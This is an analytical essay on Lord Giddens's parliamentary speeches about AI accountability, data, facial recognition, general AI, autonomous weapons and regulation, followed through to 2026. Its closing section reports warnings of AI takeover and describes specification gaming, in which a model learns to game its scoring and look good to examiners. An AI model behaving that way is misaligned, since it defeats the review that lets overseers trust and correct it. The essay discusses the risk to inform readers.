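On 12 February 2020 Giddens spent most of his six minutes asking questions. He began with two systems whose workings people do not fully understand. One was helping a disease control centre in Zhejiang, China, analyse the genetic make-up of the coronavirus in 30 minutes instead of days. The other was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games. He said it had beaten the world champion, but an earlier version did that, and AlphaGo Zero then beat the earlier versions. He asked how anyone can achieve accountability for systems "whose reasoning is opaque to us", and said the problem went "a long way beyond correcting a few faulty or biased algorithms".

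He did not explain why, but there is a good argument for his view. An auditor can often find bias from the outside by comparing how a system treats different groups, and engineers can then change the data or the thresholds. Opacity remains a problem even if the audit finds nothing wrong. A person the system has turned down still can't learn the reason or show that it is based on a mistake, and the official who relied on the system may be unable to defend the decision. Accountability requires somebody who can give reasons and change their mind if the reasons are bad.

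His examples don't illustrate this well. Other laboratories can check a viral genome, and the score settles a game of Go, so people can trust both results without knowing how the machine reached them. The difficulty is much greater when a system predicts that a child is at risk or that a prisoner will reoffend, because officials act on the prediction and may never learn whether it was right. Viscount Ridley had also told the committee's witnesses in 2017 that human experts sometimes can't explain their conclusions either. That is true, but a tribunal can question a doctor or a caseworker, and one person's odd habits affect far fewer people than a program that a whole department uses.

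Baroness Barran replied to Giddens and the other speakers, mainly about the problem Giddens considered smaller. She described a review of bias in policing, finance, recruitment and local government, along with guidelines for buying AI and a data ethics framework. She did not say how a public body should account for a decision it cannot explain.

Giddens's main constructive idea was a public data bank, or "data utility", which he had found in proposals from California. It would set standards for public data, combine them with data gathered by digital corporations, and give companies incentives to hand over their data for public uses. He saw a parallel in Toronto, where a sister company of Google was planning a high-tech district on the waterfront. The idea would weaken the companies' hold on data, but it conflicts with his warning in the same speech that authoritarian states hold "an enormous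 amount of day-to-day data on everybody". A bank that merged public and private records would put a similar amount of data within reach of the British state. Giddens didn't discuss who could use the bank or for what purpose, though its safety would depend on both. Barran did not mention data banks or Toronto. The company abandoned the Toronto project three months later.

He then turned to King's Cross in London, where a property developer had installed cameras with facial recognition. He quoted the surveillance camera code of practice, which calls for as much transparency "as possible", and suspected that procedures for checking such systems across the country were "pretty minimal". The law was weaker than his quotation implied, because only the police, local councils and a few other public authorities had to take account of the code. Private landowners could ignore it. General data protection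 law did apply to the developer, but it was not written with live face-matching in mind. Barran mentioned facial recognition only in connection with the police.

Giddens's last group of questions concerned the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, above all whether it would have regulatory powers. He also asked how long its consultation would last, although Henley had said in the 2018 debate that it was over. In April 2018 the government had promised to put the Centre on a statutory footing "in due course", according to UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making*, the Commons report that Giddens cited. The Centre's powers were still undecided nearly two years later, when Barran said only that ministers were discussing with it what statutory powers it would need. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020) shows that the bishop, who had served on the AI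 Committee and now sat on the Centre's board, was still asking for principles by which to judge public uses of AI.

### Who would enforce it?

The obvious objection to Giddens's charter is that it lists principles without naming anyone who could punish a company for breaking them. The history of Magna Carta, which he appealed to, strengthens this objection. King John agreed to it because rebel barons had taken London, and one clause allowed 25 of them to seize his castles if he broke his word. Even with that means of enforcement, the agreement failed. The Pope annulled Magna Carta within ten weeks, and civil war followed.

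The committee had thought about enforcement a little more than the essay suggests. It proposed that an outside body, perhaps the Centre, should monitor the organisations that signed the code and withdraw its seal of approval in extreme cases. That could work for a small firm that needs its customers' trust, but it would have little effect on a company whose services people use because everyone else does.

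A better reply is that Magna Carta gained its authority over generations after 1215, as later governments reissued it and Parliament and the courts came to rely on it. The committee expected something similar on a smaller scale, since it said its code could in time provide the basis for statutory regulation. On this view, the principles come first because lawmakers need to agree on what they want before they can write enforceable rules.

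Giddens himself moved in that direction as one of three co-chairs of the Berggruen Institute's *Renewing Democracy in the Digital Age* (2020), published the month after his speech on algorithms. The report proposed a legal duty of care, under which social media companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It also proposed an independent body able to penalise companies that failed to do so. The essay had included no enforcer, though this one would cover only social media. The co-chairs noted that the proposals did not necessarily reflect a consensus among the participants, but they put their names to the report.

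The comparison with kings is also misleading in one respect. John's subjects had to bargain with him or fight him because nobody in England had authority over him. Parliament, however, can pass laws that bind a company trading in Britain without the company's consent. The comparison fits better internationally, because no single legislature governs companies that operate almost everywhere. This is the best argument for the summit that Giddens and the committee wanted.

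### What became of the proposals

The summit took place in November 2023, four years after the committee's deadline. The government brought 28 countries, including the United States and China, to Bletchley Park, north-west of London, along with companies and researchers. The countries signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, a narrower subject than the common ethical framework the committee had in mind. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025.

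The non-profit Open Data Institute ran three pilots of data trusts for the government and reported on them in 2019, but trusts did not become a normal way of sharing data in Britain. Ministers put more effort into another of the committee's ideas, extending Open Banking, which lets customers pass their bank records to other firms. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create similar schemes in other industries. Such schemes give individuals more control over their own records, but not the collective voice that Giddens wanted for citizens.

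The Centre never received its statutory powers. In December 2020 a Lords follow-up report concluded that the government should move on from deciding what the ethics of AI are, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*. In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the UK Government took "seriously" the message that there was no room for complacency. But ministers let the Centre's advisory board lapse in 2023 and in 2024 renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, inside a government department.

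Of Giddens's demands, the call for companies to be held accountable has fared best. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can fine platforms up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing in their duties on illegal content and the protection of children. This is close to the model he co-signed in 2020. The Act does much less about fake news. It covers foreign interference and some knowingly false messages, but places no general duty on platforms to deal with lawful falsehoods that adults see. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA power to set rules for individual technology companies with entrenched market power. In October 2025, the CMA brought Google's search business and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms within the scope of that power.

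The law on automated decisions has instead become less strict. In 2018 ministers assured the committee that people could generally refuse to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machine. The 2025 data Act relaxed that rule for most kinds of personal data, but people keep the right to some explanation, to challenge the decision and to ask for a human to intervene.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Parliament did not then pass a law specifically on facial recognition, and in December 2025 the Home Office was still consulting on what one should contain.

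In March 2023, the government published a white paper on AI with five principles of its own, including transparency, fairness and accountability. It asked existing regulators to apply them without a new statute, much as the committee had recommended five years earlier. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

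## General AI, human control and rivalry between states

Giddens asked about superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far above the human level, several years before he gave an opinion on it. On 22 July 2014 he asked Nick Bostrom to tell the Digital Skills Committee about Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*. Bostrom answered, in the House of Lords' *Inquiry on Digital Skills* (2014), that humans rather than gorillas run the world because of slight differences between their brains. He believed that machines would one day surpass people in general intelligence and would then be powerful for the same reason.

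Giddens suggested that this might come later than 2045, the year the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted. Bostrom would not name a date. He saw a fair probability of it by mid-century, or at least by the century's end, but said it could come much sooner or much later. He expected "enormous dangers" and thought people would have to set up the right conditions beforehand to survive. He added that faster progress in computing, though good for the economy in the short run, might leave too little time to prepare.

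At the AI Committee's first evidence session, on 10 October 2017, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge said there had been no real progress towards general AI, by which he meant conscious machines. According to the House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, Giddens asked whether the field was merely slow or whether there was "a logical issue". He was referring to John Searle's Chinese room argument, which he also put to Alan Winfield a week later. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room in place of a computer, looks up incoming symbols in a rulebook and sends out the symbols it prescribes. The replies convince Chinese speakers outside, yet the person understands none of them. Giddens, who admitted leaning towards Wittgenstein, added that mastering meaning requires an agent in the real world with "a saturated knowledge of human society",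 and he did not see how AI could ever achieve this.

Bostrom replied that this fitted older AI better than the new kind. An older program might use the letter A for "apple" without being able to recognise one. A newer system learns what apples look like from many pictures, and a robot could connect that knowledge to the movements needed to pick one up. Searle had rejected a similar reply in 1980, arguing that a camera only feeds the room more symbols. But Giddens had set a different condition, which a machine has a better chance of meeting because robots can act in the world and programs can learn from a vast written record of human society. People will have to build the machines to find out whether that is enough.

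### AlphaGo, China and the race

In his speech of 19 November 2018 Giddens began with DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had beaten the world's top Go player, Ke Jie, the year before. He said that 280 million people in China had watched the five matches and that the country had plunged into an "AI fever". He called it China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

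Giddens had confused two matches. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean, by four games to one in March 2016, and Ke Jie by three games to none in May 2017. Giddens's likely source is *AI Superpowers* (2018) by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, which gives the figure of 280 million viewers for the match against Lee Sedol. The Chinese authorities restricted live coverage of the 2017 match, so a huge live audience for it would be surprising. The mistake does little to weaken his main point. China published a national AI plan in July 2017, although a plan of that size must have been in preparation well before Ke Jie lost.

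The same plan probably explains why Giddens and Baroness Rock gave different figures for Chinese state investment in AI. Giddens said that the government would directly invest $22 billion by 2020, and noticed that Rock had "quite different figures", $150 billion by 2030. The plan set targets for the size of China's core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $22 billion and $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Both peers seem to have mistaken these targets for state spending. Baroness Grender gave a third figure, $425 billion by 2020, and hoped somebody would correct her, but Hansard records no attempt by the minister to do so.

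Giddens concluded from this that China, the United States, Russia and others were in a global race, and that Britain could not match the two leaders on investment. Viscount Chandos gave better figures for the investment gap. In the latest year with full data, venture capital funds had raised $6 billion in the European Union, $26 billion in the United States and over $30 billion in China.

Such a race can also benefit groups other than states. In November 2017 Giddens had asked two security researchers whether only state-sponsored hackers would be able to use AI in cyberattacks. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, expected states to have such weapons first and a wider group to have them within ten years, as had happened with earlier kinds of attack. If he was right, criminals will also get the tools that governments are racing to build.

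Giddens hoped Britain would play a "pioneering role", backed by active state intervention. In 2017 Bostrom had suggested a possible role when he advised the country to take the moral high ground, partly because many leading researchers want to work for responsible employers. That might attract talent, but it gives other governments little reason to copy British rules. Chandos explained why in July 2023, saying that the founder of a Californian software company had once told him the EU's data protection law was in effect the global standard. Chandos attributed this to the size of the EU's market. Britain, outside the EU, could no longer rely on a market of that size.

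### The missing logical reasons

Giddens agreed with the AI Committee that progress in deep learning was not progress towards general AI. He went further than the committee in saying there were "good logical reasons why this will never happen", but did not say what they were. Wooldridge had given similar evidence, but had added that general AI, though not in sight, might still be possible.

His reasons were probably the ones he had put to Bostrom, and Searle's argument cannot support the conclusion. In the speech Giddens described general AI as AI that "mimics or surpasses human intelligence". The person in the Chinese room mimics a Chinese speaker perfectly, and the thought experiment depends on this, because Searle wanted to show that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding them. Even if he was right, machines might outperform people in science, business or war.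 Giddens had told the 2017 session that the question mattered for how far AI would enter job markets, but an employer who needs a contract translated will pay for an accurate translation whether or not the translator understands it.

His own addition about society is more useful because people can test it. A system without social knowledge should make mistakes that an ordinary member of society would not. This would be a reason to expect slow progress, but hardly a reason to say "never".

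Giddens thought that the spread of deep learning into ordinary activities would change life more than any humanlike machine. His example was financial markets, where algorithms do much of the trading with no direct human intervention. The crash of 6 May 2010 had already given good reason to take this seriously. American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs, none of them anywhere near general AI, reacted to one another faster than people could follow.

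### The cockpit and the weapon

Giddens's answer to such systems was intelligence augmentation, which he had already preferred in September 2017 to machines designed "to replace us". A navigation app augments a driver by suggesting a route, while a driverless taxi replaces the driver. In November 2018 he credited the idea to Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, but Browne had spoken about human control of weapons and never mentioned augmentation.

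The first of Giddens's two cases was the airliner, which computers already mostly fly. He told the old joke about the ideal crew of a pilot and a dog, in which the pilot feeds the dog and the dog bites the pilot for touching the controls. He said no one should want this future for humanity.

Yet flying became much safer over the decades in which computers took over more of it, so a rule that always favours human control could lead to more deaths. The difficulty is what happens when the automation fails. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet switched off over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Three weeks before Giddens spoke, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189. Software reacting to a faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down, and Boeing had left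 that software out of the pilots' manual. Both aircraft had qualified pilots, so augmentation has to mean more than keeping a person at the controls. That person needs to know what the machine is doing and have enough practice, time and authority to overrule it.

The second case was autonomous weapons, where he thought the principle mattered most. He asked about progress at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a "glass box" weapon, which he explained as one that keeps human beings "in the loop". DARPA did have a research programme on explainable AI, and people used the phrase "glass box" for its aim of making models that users could understand. But that programme was about explanation, and Giddens's description combines it with human control, which is a separate property. An officer may have to approve every shot from a system whose choice of targets nobody can explain, while a system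 that engineers understand completely may fire without human approval. Some ships' guns have done so against incoming missiles since about 1980, because a crew would have only seconds to react. A human in the loop who cannot see why the machine chose a target, or has two seconds to object, is in much the same position as the Lion Air pilots.

A weapon does not have to be sophisticated to escape control. Wooldridge had described to the committee a cheap drone with a camera, a small computer and an explosive, programmed to fly at any human being it recognised. He said a good master's student could build the software.

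Browne spent his speech on the attempt to regulate autonomous weapons. Parties to a 1980 treaty on excessively cruel weapons had handed the question to a group of government experts, who could not agree on a definition and recommended meeting again. Britain had made agreement harder because its Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it was capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". The AI Committee had asked ministers to bring this definition into line with other countries'. If Giddens was right that machines can never master meaning, no weapon could meet the British test, and rules based on it would apply to nothing. His view therefore gives an extra reason to define autonomous weapons by what they do.

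Lord Henley, replying for the government, said that it continued to engage "across government and internationally" and that he did not want to go much further at that stage. He did not mention augmentation or DARPA. The expert group was still meeting in 2025 and had not produced a treaty. By 2023, a Lords committee that included Browne was examining AI in weapon systems. Another member, the former defence chief Lord Houghton of Richmond, said that year that no British commander would want responsibility for a weapon whose judgments were beyond human control or comprehension, the two properties that Giddens had combined.

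### July 2023: Hinton, institutions and merging

On 24 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, Giddens told the House that he had studied AI for several years and had never seen anything like it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google to warn about the technology. Giddens did not "wholly agree" with Hinton's view that it threatened humanity's existence. He found the idea that machines might reproduce human consciousness, or in some way improve on it, "awesome", but argued that science rests on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace.

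This was a large change from 2018, when he had ruled out general AI for ever. He now accepted that machines might replicate consciousness, a bigger concession than accepting that they might match human performance, and he did not mention his logical reasons again. His doubts were now about the society around the machine rather than the machine's abilities. A machine might reason better than any physicist and still depend on people to build the laboratory, pay for the experiment and accept the result.

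That is a good description of science, but it does not answer Hinton. A system could do enormous harm without taking over the work of universities and journals. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who spoke just before Giddens in the debate (House of Lords, 2023), asked whether anyone would board an aircraft if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. The analogy works only if the 5% has some basis, and forecasts about AI cannot draw on anything like crash records. Even so, Giddens needed to show that institutions make the catastrophe unlikely, and he argued only that machines could not replace them.

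Other speakers disagreed about the danger. Lord St John of Bletso, who had served with Giddens on the AI Committee, saw no existential threat while work focused on narrow AI, and said general AI was still theoretical. Lord Rees of Ludlow worried less about a superintelligence taking over than about dependence on connected networks, whose failure could cut off electricity or the internet and cause breakdowns worldwide.

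Rees's fear fits with Giddens's other remark that day, that human beings and intelligent machines were progressively merging and that he did not "see much of a way back". In 2017 he had presented augmentation as a choice for designers and citizens, but six years later he described it as something that was simply happening. He did not say whether he meant implants, constant use of phones or reliance on AI for thinking and writing. If he meant either of the last two, he was plainly right that the merging had begun, and people who depend on their tools in this way are badly placed when the tools stop working.

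Giddens also expected tension between Russia, China and the West to disrupt regulation, but the history he cited in support contained errors. He said that AI was created by ARPA, later renamed DARPA, which the United States had set up in response to "Russia's Sputnik 2, which carried Yuri Gagarin into space". Sputnik 2 carried a dog, Laika, in November 1957, and Gagarin flew in Vostok 1 in April 1961, three years after ARPA was founded. Later in the debate, Lord Skidelsky traced the quest for a thinking machine to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, which took place before ARPA existed and was funded mostly by the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity.

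The claim is true in a weaker form. Military money made the field grow, though it did not create it. The US Air Force was supporting the RAND Corporation when researchers there developed one of the first AI programs in the mid-1950s, and ARPA became the main funder of American AI laboratories in the 1960s. Giddens was less convincing when he said that start-ups rather than the huge corporations were now driving much of the innovation. OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, relied on Microsoft for billions of dollars and for its computers.

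Skidelsky took Giddens's point about rivalry further. He argued that no state has an incentive to stop funding work that promises a military advantage, so there can be no pause in the middle of the race, and "the race itself has to stop". Lord Watson of Wyre Forest called this an international prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The usual ways out are repeated dealings and a way to check that the other side has kept its word.

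Viscount Camrose, the minister, mentioned Giddens when he assured the House that governing AI required global co-operation. He pointed to the safety summit planned for the autumn but did not say how it would overcome the rivalry between states. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration, so Giddens's forecast looked too gloomy at first. But in 2025 China signed the Paris statement, while Britain and the United States declined. Geopolitics did disrupt the process, as Giddens had expected, but it divided Western states from one another.

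### Proofs, reviewers and warnings

Giddens's 2018 claim that deep learning was no step towards general AI now looks wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, judged that the proof uses a completely new construction. The models behind such results come out of deep learning, and the same kind of model also writes prose and software.

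General AI in the full sense would have to work across most tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and chose their own output over better human work. These results fit Bostrom's 2017 warning to the committee against assuming that a machine which can do one thing a human does can also do the rest. They give very little support to Giddens's "never", since they show only what models could not do in one month.

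OpenAI also provided a closer test of his argument about institutions when it released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of five outside experts then accepted the proof. A program had already checked the steps, but it could only confirm that the conclusion followed from the definitions it received. Somebody still had to judge whether those definitions captured the problem physicists cared about. The reviewers, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, also objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. Machines had taken over the discovery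 and the line-by-line checking, which is more of science than Giddens seems to have expected, but people who answer to one another still decided what the result meant and who deserved credit.

None of this has reassured Hinton. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, spoke at the same event of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". These are forecasts, and people will be able to check the second within a few years. The worry behind them is that training rewards a model for scoring well, so it may learn to game the scoring instead of doing what people want. Lord Reid of Cardowan described this problem, which he called specification gaming,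 to the Lords in November 2018, less than an hour before Giddens spoke. The problem can arise even if a machine is not conscious and does not understand meaning.

The institutional argument holds up only for science, and it gives little reassurance about the danger Hinton has in mind. Reviewers can reject a bad proof because the proof does not change while they read it. A system that acts in the world and has learned to look good to its examiners is much harder to review. The merging that Giddens forecasts would make review harder still, because the more reviewers rely on AI to check AI, the less independent their judgment becomes.
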